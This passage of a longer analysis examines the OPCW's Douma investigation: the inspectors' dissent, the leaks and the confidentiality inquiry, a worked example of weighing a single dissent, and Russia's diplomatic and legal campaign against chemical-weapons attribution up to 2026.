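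Whelan had good reason to protest at the edited draft. In it, the OPCW claimed to have sufficient evidence that chlorine or a similar chemical was "likely released from cylinders". By then, the laboratories had reported on 31 of more than 100 samples. Two of the samples were swabs from inside the rooftop cylinder, and only one laboratory had found anything relevant, namely chloride and a chlorinated acid in one swab. In the same draft, the OPCW still called for engineers to assess the damage to the cylinders and roofs.

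His protest largely worked. Before publishing the interim report, the OPCW removed both the phrase "high levels" and the claim about the cylinders. But it did not restore the doubts about the symptoms or a statement that the compounds were present only in traces. Four staff members, including Henderson, had persuaded Barrek to add that statement, but he reversed his decision a day before publication. al-bab's *The Douma chemical weapons investigation and the role of Ian Henderson*, which reconstructs this from the leaked emails, points out that readers could have misunderstood either version. However, the OPCW could have stated the amounts and explained why small amounts were to be expected after two weeks.

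Henderson also says a colleague mediating the dispute told him that the "first floor", meaning the Director-General's office, had said "we have to make it sound like we found something". He offered to identify the colleague in the man's presence. The claim would be serious if true, but it rests on Henderson's memory of what the colleague said he had been told.

On 5 July, the day before the interim report came out, three US officials briefed the FFM team on their own evidence that a chemical attack had taken place. An anonymous inspector called this unacceptable pressure, according to the Ron Paul Institute's *New leaks shatter OPCW’s attacks on Douma whistleblowers* (2020), republished from The Grayzone, a news site that champions the two dissenters. States may give the OPCW information, but the Convention forbids them to try to influence its staff, and briefing the inspectors directly just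 before publication came close to breaking that rule. The published report was weaker than the edited draft of two weeks earlier, so if the officials wanted a stronger one, they didn't get it.

### Henderson's separate study

In a work plan dated 26 June, Barrek assigned Henderson to study the cylinders. According to Henderson, the plan was for "a thorough analysis and assessment". The OPCW's investigators say he was asked only to list the confidential information on the cylinders and work out what further studies would need.

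After the interim report, a "core team" took over the investigation. Henderson says only one of its members, a paramedic, had been to Douma. He thought nobody else on the team could supervise an engineering study, and he approached outside companies in July. Barrek told him to stop. At the end of that month, Henderson commented on the minutes of a meeting about the cylinders, and Barrek complained that people not on the team list should stay out of the matter.

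Henderson went ahead and recruited university professors in August to run the calculations. He says that the Chief of Cabinet, Sébastien Braha, told him he saw no reason not to do both studies, and that the Director of the Inspectorate signed an authorisation. The investigators accept that the authorisation exists, but they say Henderson obtained it more than a month after recruiting the professors, from an official who did not know about Barrek's instruction. They also say he had told the professors that the OPCW was officially engaging them. He had promised to share only public material, but the investigators found documents and images in the OPCW's most sensitive category, "Highly Protected", on a USB drive he had given the professors.

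These are serious findings, and Henderson has not answered them by saying in general terms that he followed the confidentiality rules. But al-bab understands that the OPCW paid two universities for their help with the study. If so, it was more official than the investigators implied by calling it "a personal document".

The FFM's three outside experts delivered their results in December 2018. Henderson received his own results in late January and wrote a summary, which he gave to colleagues on paper for comment. He regarded this as peer review, but the investigators thought he had shown confidential material to at least seven people who had no need to see it.

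On 26 February 2019 Henderson tried to hand the summary to Barrek, who said he had instructions not to accept it. Two days later Henderson left it in the OPCW's secure archive. Braha ordered its removal and told him to "remove all traces" of its delivery or storage there. The phrase became notorious, but the order applied only to the archive. The FFM kept a copy, and the IIT later received the paper too. On 1 March the FFM published its final report without mentioning Henderson's conclusions.

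### The leaks

Both men first complained in private. Henderson asked the OPCW's managers to let the team that wrote the final report explain to the inspectors who had visited Douma what had changed since the summer. He also asked them to bring in the three experts so that he could compare his calculations with theirs, and he asked for an investigation of how management had handled the case. In a memo to Fernando Arias, the Director-General, he promised to "humbly apologise" if he turned out to be wrong. The managers refused all three requests. He says one reason they gave was that it would "play into the Russian narrative".

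Whelan had left the OPCW in August 2018, when his contract ended. He wrote to Arias in March and April 2019 to object that the final report left out the German military toxicologists who had doubted that chlorine killed the victims. Arias replied on 7 June but, according to Whelan (2026), addressed none of his points and reminded him of his secrecy agreement.

By then Henderson's paper was public. The critics in the Working Group on Syria, Propaganda and Media had posted it around 13 May. The OPCW suspended Henderson and escorted him out of the building.

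Someone had probably passed the paper to Russia earlier. On 26 April Russia had sent the OPCW a nine-page critique of the final report, and al-bab's *OPCW chief speaks about the Douma leaked document* (2019) compares passages from the two texts. The Russian authors wrote of a "high probability" that both cylinders "were placed" manually "rather than dropped from an aircraft". Henderson had written of a "higher probability" that both "were manually placed" there "rather than being delivered from aircraft". Similar phrases in the same order are unlikely to be a coincidence, but they do not show that either inspector gave Russia the paper. At least seven other people had seen it, and Russian agents had tried to hack the OPCW's wifi a year earlier.

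In October 2019 the Courage Foundation, which supports whistleblowers and has close ties to WikiLeaks, brought a former inspector before a sympathetic panel in Brussels. He appeared as "Alex", and al-bab now identifies him as Whelan. The panel unanimously said it was convinced that the FFM's conclusions were flawed. Nobody outside the room could check this against the documents at the time, because WikiLeaks didn't publish the first one until late November and released nine more over the following weeks. The first draft did not support Alex's reported claim that it described a non-chemical event.

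The panel's best-known member was José Bustani, the OPCW's first Director-General. The United States had engineered his removal in 2002, while preparing to invade Iraq, because it feared that his talks with Baghdad about inspections would obstruct the invasion. This taught him that a powerful state could force its will on the organisation, but it also gave him a reason to expect misconduct, and he said the evidence confirmed "doubts and suspicions I already had". His support is good evidence that the complaints deserved a hearing, but he was a diplomat and had no special knowledge of cylinders or chlorine.

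Henderson spoke on 20 January 2020 at an informal meeting of Security Council members that Russia had called. He said that by July 2018 the team had "serious misgivings" about whether a chemical attack had happened, and that the final report had reversed that view. He also said he was not a whistleblower and still held the OPCW in the highest regard.

The campaign continued after the OPCW responded. In March 2021, 25 people, including Bustani and former inspectors, backed an appeal to Arias for transparency, which the Courage Foundation announced in *Leading International Voices and Chemical Weapons Experts Call for Accountability and Transparency* (2021). The appeal, the foundation's *Statement of Concern*, includes Bustani's argument that an organisation confident in its investigation should have no difficulty answering the inspectors.

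### What the confidentiality inquiry found

Arias opened an inquiry in July 2019, led by his deputy. Investigators from outside the OPCW interviewed 29 people and examined emails and other records. In their report of 6 February 2020, they concluded that both men had broken the confidentiality rules, but they could not establish that either had sent Henderson's paper to the Working Group.

They said that Henderson had played "a minor supporting role" in the Douma investigation and had not been a member of the FFM, because his name was not in the mandates for its missions. Henderson had already said in his UN statement that the OPCW had notified Syria that he was joining as an FFM member. He listed five trips and had led the group on three.

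The two accounts differ more in tone than in substance. In both, he measured the scene at Location 4 and helped process the cylinders. Since the dispute is about cylinders, that is more than a minor role. But the Working Group is also wrong to claim that he led the investigation of them. His own list of trips does not include Location 2, and he examined the cylinder from that building only after the Syrian authorities had moved it.

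The investigators stressed that the inspector had not seen the witness interviews, the laboratory results or the outside experts' assessments. Only the experts' assessments matter much for a question about steel and concrete, and he had not seen them because the FFM did not show them to him.

The investigators' main point against Whelan was that he had confirmed in writing that he and the other drafters agreed to the interim report. This is probably true, since Henderson also says that the team agreed on the text, apart from how to describe the laboratory results. But the investigators neither quote nor date Whelan's confirmation, so it is unclear whether he gave it before Barrek removed the statement about traces. In any case, he could accept an interim report that left the main question open and still object to a final report that answered it.

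They also argued that Whelan had missed the last seven months, when the FFM did most of its analysis and "received the results of sampling and analysis". This is misleading about the chemistry, because the edited draft shows that the first laboratory results arrived on 22 May 2018, three months before Whelan left, and already included several of the findings on which the IIT later relied. The work he missed was that of the engineers and the second group of toxicologists.

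When Arias presented the report to the member states, he said that the inspectors' conclusions were "erroneous, uninformed, and wrong". The investigators had examined who showed which documents to whom, not whether those conclusions were correct. An inspector who breached confidentiality could still be right about physical evidence such as a crater.

### Were the inspectors sincere?

Henderson and Whelan were probably sincere. Henderson asked for a technical meeting at which the three experts could have exposed his mistakes in an afternoon, and someone who only wanted to embarrass his employer would be unlikely to ask for that. Whelan spent months writing to Arias and to former colleagues before he appeared in Brussels. Neither man had an obvious career interest in the dispute, and Henderson lost his post shortly before his contract was due to end.

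There is some evidence on the other side. Henderson apparently misled the professors, and after the leak he told officials he was glad people could finally read his paper. Alex's reported account of the first draft went beyond its text. This suggests both became advocates for their own conclusions, as sincere people often do when nobody will answer them.

The inspectors' sincerity has little bearing on whether they were right. Henderson could honestly believe that no helicopter would fly below 500 metres and still be wrong about how high this one flew.

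### Did the OPCW treat them fairly?

The OPCW censured Whelan and barred him from working for it again. He appealed to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes at many international bodies, and in late 2025 it ruled in his favour. According to Kevork Almassian, in *Whistleblower Vindicated*, the tribunal set aside the OPCW's decisions of 2020 and 2022 and awarded Whelan 20,000 euros in damages and 2,000 in costs, though he had asked for 350,000.

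The tribunal found that the OPCW had not properly informed him of the charges. The investigators had complained that he "refused to cooperate", but he had responded to their invitation with questions about the procedure and scope of the inquiry, and the tribunal's finding suggests that he needed to ask them.

The case also revealed internal messages. In August 2019 Whelan emailed two officials who had gone to Germany with him to meet the toxicologists, hoping they would help him reach Arias. They passed the email to the Chief of Cabinet, who answered that the Director-General's instructions were "to not engage with this person". The same day, Whelan says, the OPCW told him he was a suspect in the leak. The OPCW told the tribunal that he had handed over his Douma work by 12 July 2018, but Arias had written to him that he remained on the team until early August.

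Whelan's supporters read more into the ruling than it contains. Maté (2026), in *‘Highly Protected’*, quotes an OPCW submission stating that the toxicologists' information "was not included in the Final Report", and presents this as an admission of censorship. In that passage, the OPCW was arguing that Whelan's letters to Arias contained secret material. The passage confirms that the FFM left out the consultation but does not explain why. The omission was still wrong, because the FFM cited the toxicologists it consulted later and readers needed to know about the earlier ones' doubts.

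The ruling concerned Whelan's employment, not the evidence on Douma, and it does not cover Henderson. His case is more mixed, because the rules he broke protect witnesses who could have been killed if their names had leaked. The OPCW was entitled to discipline him for taking Highly Protected files out on a USB drive. But it had no good reason to refuse a meeting about his calculations, which could have been held in private with everyone bound to secrecy.

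The OPCW also damaged its own credibility in the first days after the leak, when its press office denied that Henderson had ever been a member of the FFM. That may have been technically correct, but it gave the impression that he had nothing to do with the investigation. On 28 May 2019, about two weeks after the leak, Arias acknowledged that Henderson had helped the FFM collect information at some of the sites in Douma. Critics could then say, with some justification, that the OPCW had tried to hide his role.

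### What one dissent is worth

Outsiders who cannot follow the engineering may still wonder how much an inspector's dissent should lower their confidence in a finding. That depends on how much more often inspectors dissent from wrong findings than from right ones. The following numbers are invented for illustration and are not estimates for Douma.

Suppose someone is 95% sure of a finding, and dissent is twice as likely when a finding is wrong. Of 1,000 such findings, 950 are right and 50 are wrong. If inspectors dissent from 20% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones, they will dissent from 190 right findings and 20 wrong ones. So 190 of the 210 findings that draw a dissent, or about 90%, are right.

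The same calculation is quicker with odds. The starting odds are 19 to 1 that the finding is right, and dividing by two gives 9.5 to 1. Other ratios give these results:

| How much likelier dissent is when the finding is wrong | Confidence after one dissent |
| --- | --- |
| Equally likely | 95% |
| Twice as likely | 90% |
| 5 times as likely | 79% |
| 10 times as likely | 66% |
| 19 times as likely | 50% |

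A single dissent should therefore worry people, but it would take an extraordinarily reliable dissenter to overturn a well-supported finding.

How much a dissent should lower confidence in a finding also depends on the size of the team. Suppose 20 people work on a case, and each independently has a 5% chance of dissenting if the finding is right and a 10% chance if it is wrong. The chance that at least one of them dissents is 64% for a right finding and 88% for a wrong one. Learning only that somebody dissented then lowers confidence in the finding from 95% to about 93%, because a large team is likely to produce a dissenter even when it is right.

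Two dissenters are stronger evidence than one, especially if they reached their views separately. Whelan objected to the chemistry and toxicology and Henderson to the engineering, so their judgments were partly independent, although Whelan knew about Henderson's paper before it leaked. Henderson also told Arias that about 20 inspectors believed the final report did not reflect the views of everyone who had gone to Douma. According to the edited draft, the FFM team for Damascus had nine inspectors, so many of those 20 must have been colleagues outside it. They have not published their reasons, and it is hard to know how much they had seen.

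Their silence is not strong evidence that they agreed with the OPCW either. The Grayzone obtained an email from an unnamed former senior official who claimed to have stayed quiet out of fear for their family. Even without such a fear, staff who had watched the OPCW escort Henderson out had an obvious reason to say nothing.

This method is for people who know that someone disagreed but not why. When the dissenters' reasons are public, as they are here, it makes more sense to judge them directly. Whelan was right about the edited draft, as the OPCW effectively conceded by changing it. He was also right that the toxicologists' doubts belonged in the final report, though the chemical samples still favour chlorine gas. Henderson's case against an air drop mostly fails at Location 2. It is stronger at Location 4, but falls well short of showing that somebody placed the cylinder there by hand.

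### The 44 months without a detailed answer

The OPCW gave two reasons for leaving Henderson's conclusions out of the final report. In May 2019 Arias said that the paper "pointed at possible attribution", which was outside the FFM's mandate. This is a poor reason, because the FFM published its own experts' view that the damage fitted falling cylinders. Only Syria and Russia had aircraft over Douma, so that view pointed at a culprit as clearly as Henderson's "manually placed" did. By February 2020 the OPCW was saying that the paper was unauthorised private work based on incomplete information. Both explanations can be true, but neither addresses Henderson's calculations.

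Arias also said in May 2019 that the FFM had weighed the information in Henderson's paper with the other evidence. This is hard to reconcile with Henderson's account, in which the team leader refused to take the paper three days before publication and another official then kept the archive copy locked up and unread. One member of the core team had read and commented on a draft, so the FFM may have known the main arguments. If it discussed them, a short note explaining why it rejected them would have been enough.

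The OPCW also did not publish the three expert studies that it preferred to Henderson's. Russia asked for them, and the OPCW refused in order to protect the experts. Russia then said it wanted only their reasoning, not their names, but according to its representative at the OPCW, the OPCW refused again, citing confidentiality. He suggested that the studies might not exist. The IIT's later summary of them makes that very unlikely, but until it appeared, outsiders had no way to rule that out. It was reasonable to protect the experts' identities after the attempted Russian hack, but the OPCW could have done so and still published the impact speeds and material strengths.

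The OPCW replied briefly to Russia's and Syria's technical criticisms in May 2019, but it did not answer Henderson's argument in detail until the IIT's report of 27 January 2023, 44 months after the leak. Some of that delay was unavoidable, because the IIT was a new team with other cases to finish and wanted fresh models and drop tests. But the FFM's experts did not need new tests to explain the weakness in Henderson's argument about Location 2. They could have explained in the summer of 2019 why his figure of 500 metres made such a difference. Instead, the most detailed public rebuttal in those years came from Bellingcat, which had to work from leaked documents and photographs.

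## Vetoes, votes and legal objections: Russia's campaign against attribution

The leaked papers concerned a single attack, but Russia had opposed the existing system of attribution since the autumn before. It first used vetoes in the UN Security Council and then, alongside Syria, votes and legal arguments at the OPCW. Diplomats did most of this on the record, so there is much less doubt about it than about the dents in the cylinders.

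The table lists the main votes. The June 2018 figures are in the OPCW's *Report of the Fourth Special Session* (2018), and those for later that year are in McLeish's review in *Chemical weapons*.

| Date | Body | Proposal | For | Against | Abstained | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 24 October 2017 | Security Council | Extend the JIM by a year | 11 | 2 | 2 | Russian veto |
| 16 November 2017 | Security Council | Extend the JIM by a year (US draft) | 11 | 2 | 2 | Russian veto |
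| 16 November 2017 | Security Council | Extend the JIM on Russia's terms | 4 | 7 | 4 | Rejected |
| 17 November 2017 | Security Council | Extend the JIM by 30 days | 12 | 2 | 1 | Russian veto |
| 27 June 2018 | OPCW Conference | Give the OPCW the job of attribution | 82 | 24 | 26 | Adopted |
| October 2018 | OPCW Executive Council | Budget for 2019 | 27 | 5 | 8 | One vote short |
| November 2018 | OPCW Conference | Set up a working group to review the June decision | 30 | 82 | 31 | Rejected |
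| November 2018 | OPCW Conference | Budget for 2019 | 99 | 27 | 18 | Adopted |
| 21 April 2021 | OPCW Conference | Suspend some of Syria's rights | 87 | 15 | 34 | Adopted |

Russia could veto any resolution in the Security Council, but it had only one of 193 votes in the OPCW's Conference and lost every time there.

### The vetoes that ended the JIM

The JIM's mandate ran until 17 November 2017, and its report on the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun was due on 26 October. The Security Council voted on a one-year extension two days before the report came out. Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, first proposed waiting until 7 November so that members could read the report. According to the UN's summary, he said that voting first would put the cart before the horse, and that Russia would accept clear and incontrovertible evidence of guilt. The Council rejected the delay by 8 votes to 4, and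 Russia then vetoed the extension.

Taken alone, this was a defensible position. Waiting would still have left ten days to renew the mandate, and Ethiopia, which voted for the extension, said that nobody could overlook Russia's concerns. Supporters of an early renewal had a practical reason to hurry, because a late renewal in 2016 had stopped the JIM's work for months. Uruguay's representative recalled that many of the JIM's experienced staff had left.

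The report blamed Syria. Russian officials disputed it at a press conference on 2 November, and Russia demanded substantial reform of the JIM's methods before it would let the work continue, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Vetoes End Syria CW Probe*. On 16 November the Security Council voted on two rival drafts. Russia vetoed the American draft, the tenth time it had blocked Council action on Syria, according to UN News' *Security Council again fails to extend panel investigating use of chemical weapons*. Only Russia, Bolivia, Kazakhstan and China voted for the other draft, which Bolivia tabled and TASS described as Russian. Nebenzia said that the states voting against it would bear full responsibility for the end of the JIM.

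The next day Japan proposed extending the JIM's mandate for 30 days while members continued talking. Russia vetoed that too, as *Security Council fails at fresh attempt to renew panel investigating chemical weapons* (2017) reports, and the mandate expired the same day. This veto is hard to reconcile with Nebenzia's request in October for time to discuss the report calmly, which Japan's draft would have provided. Russia was evidently willing to keep the JIM under different rules, but it preferred to let the JIM end rather than continue unchanged.

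For the next 19 months, until the IIT began work, neither the Security Council nor the OPCW had a team investigating who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The attacks on Saraqib and Douma took place during that period.

### The special session of June 2018

On 30 May 2018, eleven countries, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan and the United States, asked for a special session of the OPCW's Conference. No State Party had requested one since 2002, according to a British government statement in Parallel Parliament's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2018). China, Iran, Russia, Syria and Venezuela issued a joint statement doubting that the eleven cared about their commitments under the treaty.

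Representatives of 152 countries came to The Hague. The dispute began with the agenda, which the Conference approved by 98 votes to 9. Britain then introduced its draft decision with the support of 30 other states. Kazakhstan, Belarus, Venezuela, Iran and Burundi each proposed an amendment, but none won more than 23 votes. Russia and China withdrew their competing draft in favour of one from Burundi, which Burundi withdrew after the British text passed.

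The decision needed two-thirds of the votes for or against, or 71 of 106, and it got 82. If the 26 abstentions had counted as votes cast, the threshold would have been 88 and the decision would have failed.

Some of the 24 votes against came from countries that were not Syria's friends. India voted against all five amendments and then against the decision itself, citing "incomplete consultations", according to Scroll.in's *India condemns use of chemical weapons but votes against decision*. Botswana and the Philippines also voted no. Malaysia, where assassins had used the nerve agent VX the year before, later called the new mandate a "rushed job". The Conference had taken two days to make the largest change in the OPCW's work since its founding, and some governments with no stake in Syria thought that was too fast.

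In paragraph 10 of the text, the Conference told the Secretariat to identify those behind chemical attacks in Syria. In paragraph 20, it allowed any State Party investigating a possible attack on its own territory to ask the Director-General for experts who could help identify the culprits. Russia objected mostly to paragraph 10, though paragraph 20 later became more dangerous to it.

### A hacking attempt and a budget one vote short

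On 13 April 2018, six days after the Douma attack and one day before the FFM team reached Damascus, officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, went near the OPCW's headquarters in The Hague. They had equipment for intercepting and manipulating wifi traffic. Dutch military intelligence stopped them and escorted them out of the country that day. The Dutch defence minister described the operation in a letter to parliament on 4 October. Fernando Arias, by then Director-General, told the Executive Council on 9 October that his staff had found no sign of compromised information.

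The timing suggests that the officers were interested in Douma, but that spring the OPCW was also examining the nerve agent attack in Salisbury, England, which Britain blamed on Russia. They may have been seeking information on either case or both.

At the same October session, the Executive Council voted on the 2019 budget, which included money to carry out the June decision. McLeish records that the states opposed to the decision now opposed that funding. The draft got 27 votes, one fewer than the 28 it needed. Only five members voted against it, but eight abstained, and an abstention in the Council has the same effect as a vote against. Russia's alternative budget got 6 votes for and 21 against.

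The budget then went to the Conference in November. The OPCW usually passes its budget by consensus, and this was the first time its members had to vote on one, according to the Reuters report in The Moscow Times (2018). Iran and Russia proposed three changes and lost each time. The Conference passed the budget and, in a separate vote of 94 to 26, set up a special fund for the computer systems that attribution would need. It also rejected a proposal by Russia and China for a working group to review the June decision.

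Opponents had more success at the Review Conference that began the next day, a meeting held about every five years to assess the treaty. Its final document required consensus, which the states did not reach. France read out a declaration for 57 states, and Russia read one for 26. In *Covering the CWC Conference of States Parties and 4th Review Conference*, Sanders-Zakre (2018) called the lack of a final document a bad political signal but considered the money for attribution a notable gain. The money mattered more, because the IIT needed it to pay staff and could work without a final document.

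### Refusing to answer the IIT

After the IIT was set up, Syria ignored its requests and Russia told the team it had no legal basis. When the team published its first report, on the Ltamenah attacks, Nebenzia accused the experts of working "without even the slightest traces of due diligence", and Syria denied everything, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *Russia* reported in April 2020.

Syria's refusal was consistent with its legal position, because a reply might have looked like an admission that the IIT had authority. But governments often deny that an international court has jurisdiction and still argue the merits in case the court disagrees. Syria could likewise have sent the IIT its flight logs under protest. If the logs cleared its air force, Syria withheld strong evidence in its own defence to preserve a legal objection.

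### Did the OPCW exceed its powers?

An act is ultra vires when it goes beyond the legal powers of the body that performed it. Russia, Iran, Syria and their supporters have argued that the June 2018 decision was such an act. Put together, their statements make this argument:

1. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives the OPCW no power to say who used a chemical weapon.
2. Only the Security Council may make such findings about states.
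3. A new power would require an amendment to the Convention, and a majority vote at a Conference cannot amend a treaty.
4. The June 2018 decision is therefore invalid, and the IIT has no legal standing.

The point about amendments is correct. Under Article XV of the Convention, a majority of all States Parties must vote for an ordinary amendment, with none against, and it must then be ratified. A majority in 2018 was 97 states, so the 82 votes for the decision would not have been enough, and Syria could have blocked an amendment alone. But supporters of the decision said that attribution was already within the Convention's scope, so they did not present the decision as an amendment.

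The claim about the Security Council is much weaker. Russia told the Conference that only the Security Council may take coercive measures against states, and that attribution is "one of the most important elements of that competency". But a report that names an air force does not coerce anyone. The International Court of Justice dealt with a similar argument in 1962, after the Soviet Union and other members had refused to pay for UN peacekeeping operations. The Soviet Union held that such operations were the Security Council's business alone. The court answered, in *Certain Expenses of the United Nations*, that the UN Charter gives the Security Council "primary" but not exclusive responsibility for peace and security, although only the Council can order coercive action. The OPCW's Conference also used the word "primary" in the preamble to its 2018 decision.

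The Convention also implies that the OPCW should reach a view before the Security Council does. The Conference must bring particularly grave cases to the UN's attention, and it can hardly report that a state has used chemical weapons without some idea of which state was responsible. Article XII also explicitly allows the Conference to suspend a state's rights, which is closer to coercion than attribution is.

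The dispute therefore depends on the first premise, that the Convention gives no power to attribute. Iran said most plainly that the treaty gave neither the Director-General nor the Secretariat the right or duty to assign responsibility. No article explicitly grants that power, but in the preamble to the decision the Conference relied on several provisions taken together. Under Article VIII, it may take decisions on any matter related to the Convention, must oversee the treaty's implementation and must review compliance. Under the Verification Annex, inspectors investigating an alleged attack must also report any information that might help identify the origin of the weapons. The Conference borrowed this language in paragraph 10, where it ordered the Secretariat to identify the perpetrators by reporting "all information potentially relevant to the origin of those chemical weapons".

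The best argument for the OPCW starts from Article I, in which every State Party promises never to use chemical weapons. The Conference has to review whether states keep that promise, and for Syria it cannot do so without some means of finding out who dropped sarin on Ltamenah. The International Court of Justice accepted this kind of reasoning in 1949, when it held that the UN has powers its Charter does not mention if they are essential to its duties. In 1962 it added that the UN is presumed to be within its powers when it acts appropriately to fulfil one of its stated purposes.

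There is also a respectable legal case against attribution. The treaty's drafters described investigations of alleged use in detail, including deadlines and the contents of reports. They told inspectors to report on where a weapon came from, but did not ask them to identify who used it. The two can differ, since an armed group may fire a shell it stole from an army. In 1996 the court refused to answer a question from the World Health Organization about the legality of nuclear weapons, because the question was outside that agency's field. In a 2014 case about whaling, it held that resolutions passed without the support of all parties to a treaty, including the state in dispute, do not count as an agreement on what the treaty means. The 82 votes of June 2018 therefore cannot settle the interpretation by themselves.

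On balance, the OPCW's reading is better when the suspect is a State Party. The IIT establishes facts and leaves judgments about compliance to the Executive Council and the Conference, so its work is a step in a review that the treaty requires. This reasoning applies less directly to Islamic State, which never joined the Convention, but investigators cannot know before they start whether the culprit is a state.

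No court has ruled on Russia's legal objection. The Convention lets the Conference or the Executive Council ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion if the UN General Assembly authorises it. The supporters of attribution had large majorities and should have sought one. They would have risked delay and an unwelcome answer, but a favourable opinion would have greatly weakened the argument Russia still uses. The legal dispute has no bearing on who dropped the cylinders, because a team without proper authority can still get its facts right.

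### The objections about method

Friendlier governments also complained about how the investigators worked. Egypt voted to extend the JIM in October 2017, but its representative said that the JIM had to improve its methods and visit the sites of attacks.

The complaint is serious even if nobody lied. In towns held by the opposition, local networks warned people about aircraft, rescued the injured, collected samples and put investigators in touch with witnesses. Investigators who could not go there depended on these networks for several kinds of evidence. A bias in the networks could have affected all of it, so agreement between a witness's account and a soil sample would be weaker evidence than it seemed.

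The OPCW responds to objections about access by saying that Syria kept the IIT out. This is a good answer to Syria, which could have let the team in at any time. It is less convincing for the period when opposition groups held the towns, because fighting would often have kept inspectors away even if Damascus had let them in.

When others have collected the samples, the OPCW relies on independent laboratories and checks each item against other evidence. This works better for sarin than for chlorine. The JIM concluded that the sarin at Khan Shaykhun had most likely been made with a precursor from Syria's own stockpile, so a local group that wanted to fake the samples would have needed material from that stockpile. Chlorine can't be traced to a stockpile in this way, so the objection to samples collected by others is stronger for Saraqib. It is weaker for Douma, because the FFM took many of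 the samples itself in front of Syrian officials.

The findings also make a simple bias against Assad less likely. The FFM confirmed only a minority of the allegations it examined, and the IIT's Marea report blamed an enemy of Assad. But these facts do not rule out errors in a particular case.

Russia has not applied its own standard consistently. After Assad's fall, Nebenzia argued in *Statement by Permanent Representative Vassily Nebenzia at a UNSC Briefing* that nobody could now preserve a chain of custody, because armed groups had controlled much of Syria and air strikes had wrecked many sites. He called new inspections unjustified and urged the Secretariat to analyse the material it had collected in earlier years. His concern about the sites is reasonable, since investigators need to authenticate any document they find in a looted base. But Russia had spent years dismissing the earlier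 material, partly because the investigators had not visited the sites, and accepting both objections would rule out all evidence from Syria.

Russia also sends samples to the OPCW from its own side of the front in Ukraine, where it accuses Ukrainian forces of using toxic chemicals. *Statement by Kirill Lysogorsky, Head of the Russian Delegation* (2025) calls the results "documented evidence" and stresses that an OPCW-certified laboratory did the analysis. The OPCW defends its use of samples from Syrian rescuers in much the same way. Russia evidently accepts that samples collected by one side in a war can still have value.

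### Western money and Western staff

The suspicion that the West controls the OPCW has some basis in appearances. The two Directors-General in charge during the Douma investigations came from Turkey and Spain, both NATO members, and Turkey had backed Assad's opponents. Outsiders also cannot easily check that staff obey the ban on taking instructions from governments. In its 2018 decision, the Conference encouraged the Director-General to recruit from as wide a range of countries as possible.

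In April 2026 Russia's Security Council, which advises the president, said that British contributions were the main source of money for the OPCW's mission in Syria, according to TASS's *Russian Security Council highlights political bias of OPCW technical mission in Syria* (2026). The available figures do not support this. In March Britain's ambassador to the OPCW, Rampling, said in *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* that Britain had given just over 3 million pounds to the trust fund for Syria since December 2024. In September, according to the United Nations transcript, Somalia's representative put the cost of the work at 9.1 million for 2026 and 11.3 million for 2027, presumably in euros, and the US representative said that the fund now covered expected expenses for both years. Unless Britain has since given several times as much, most of the money came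 from elsewhere.

Still, relying on donations from governments with a stake in the outcome invites this kind of attack. Rampling himself called for more money from the regular budget, to which all members contribute. Russia objects to that too, and Lysogorsky complained that votes on the budget impose financial obligations on states that reject the underlying decisions. If investigators could accept neither voluntary nor compulsory contributions, they would have no money to work with.

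### How Syria lost its rights and got them back

In July 2020, after the first IIT report, the Executive Council required Syria to take a set of measures. Syria did not complete them, and the Conference suspended some of Syria's rights on 21 April 2021, nine days after the IIT published its report on Saraqib. Excluding abstentions, 85 per cent of votes supported the suspension, compared with 77 per cent for the attribution decision in 2018. Votes against fell from 24 to 15. Russia's position had thus lost support since the IIT began to publish, although abstentions rose from 26 to 34.

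The suspension did little to pressure Assad into cooperating. Three months after the vote, his government reported the loss of the Douma cylinders, and Syria cooperated only after he fled.

Under the 2021 terms, the suspension would last until the Director-General reported that Syria had completed every measure. The new government could not do this quickly, so on 28 November 2025 the Conference allowed the Executive Council to restore Syria's rights "taking into account any progress made", and declared that this set no precedent (OPCW, *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic*, 2025). Qatar then drafted the decision to restore them, and 66 other states co-sponsored it (Abdulghany, *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*, 2026). The Executive Council adopted it by consensus on 9 July 2026.

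In September 2026, 19 issues with Syria's original chemical weapons declaration were still unresolved, and they may involve large quantities of undeclared agents and munitions. The OPCW's members had sensibly rewarded a new government for cooperating, but they had not established that the old programme was gone.

### Russia's lost elections

Russia welcomed the consensus, though it had no seat on the Executive Council at the time. It had failed to win one in November 2023, for the first time in the organisation's history, and twice more after that. In the November 2025 election the seats went to Slovenia, Slovakia and Ukraine (Krychkovska, 2025, *Ukraine elected to Executive Council of Organisation for Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*).

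On 24 November 2026 Russia lost for the fourth time in a row, in an election for two Eastern European seats for the 2027 to 2029 term. Poland won 117 votes, Estonia 111 and Russia 46, according to Ukrainian foreign ministry figures carried by the Ukrainian news agency UNN (2026). The Russian state agency Sputnik (2026) confirmed the result without giving the count. If each state voted for two candidates, 137 states took part and about a third of them voted for Russia.

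These defeats began after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and much of the campaign against its candidacy concerned reports that its troops use toxic chemicals there. Russia held a seat for most of the years it fought attribution in Syria, so the defeats should not be read as a verdict on Syria.

Vladimir Tarabrin, Russia's ambassador to the OPCW, responded that states with shared military and political interests now held more than a third of the Executive Council, the Russian broadcaster Vesti (2026) reported. If his count is right, his point has some merit, because such a bloc could block any decision of substance, though it could not pass one alone. These decisions need 28 of the Council's 41 votes, and a bloc of at least 14 would leave at most 27. Opponents of attribution had held up the budget in the same way in October 2018.

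### Why Moscow still rejects the IIT

Russia no longer has an ally in Damascus to protect from the IIT, but it has not changed its position. In October 2025 Tarabrin said that any effort to identify violators "goes beyond the mandate of the Convention" (TASS, *OPCW has no right to identify users of chemical weapons*, 2025). In November Lysogorsky repeated that Russia does not recognise attribution by the OPCW. He also wrongly claimed that taking key decisions by vote is contrary to the Convention; Article VIII provides for votes when consensus fails.

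At the Security Council in September 2026, Russia's representative again denied that the Secretariat's attribution work was legitimate. He said that Russia still doubted the findings against Assad's government and recalled that Islamic State had also used chemical weapons. He cited the FFM's reports on Marea as support, but the finding that Islamic State was responsible for that attack came from the IIT, the team Russia rejects.

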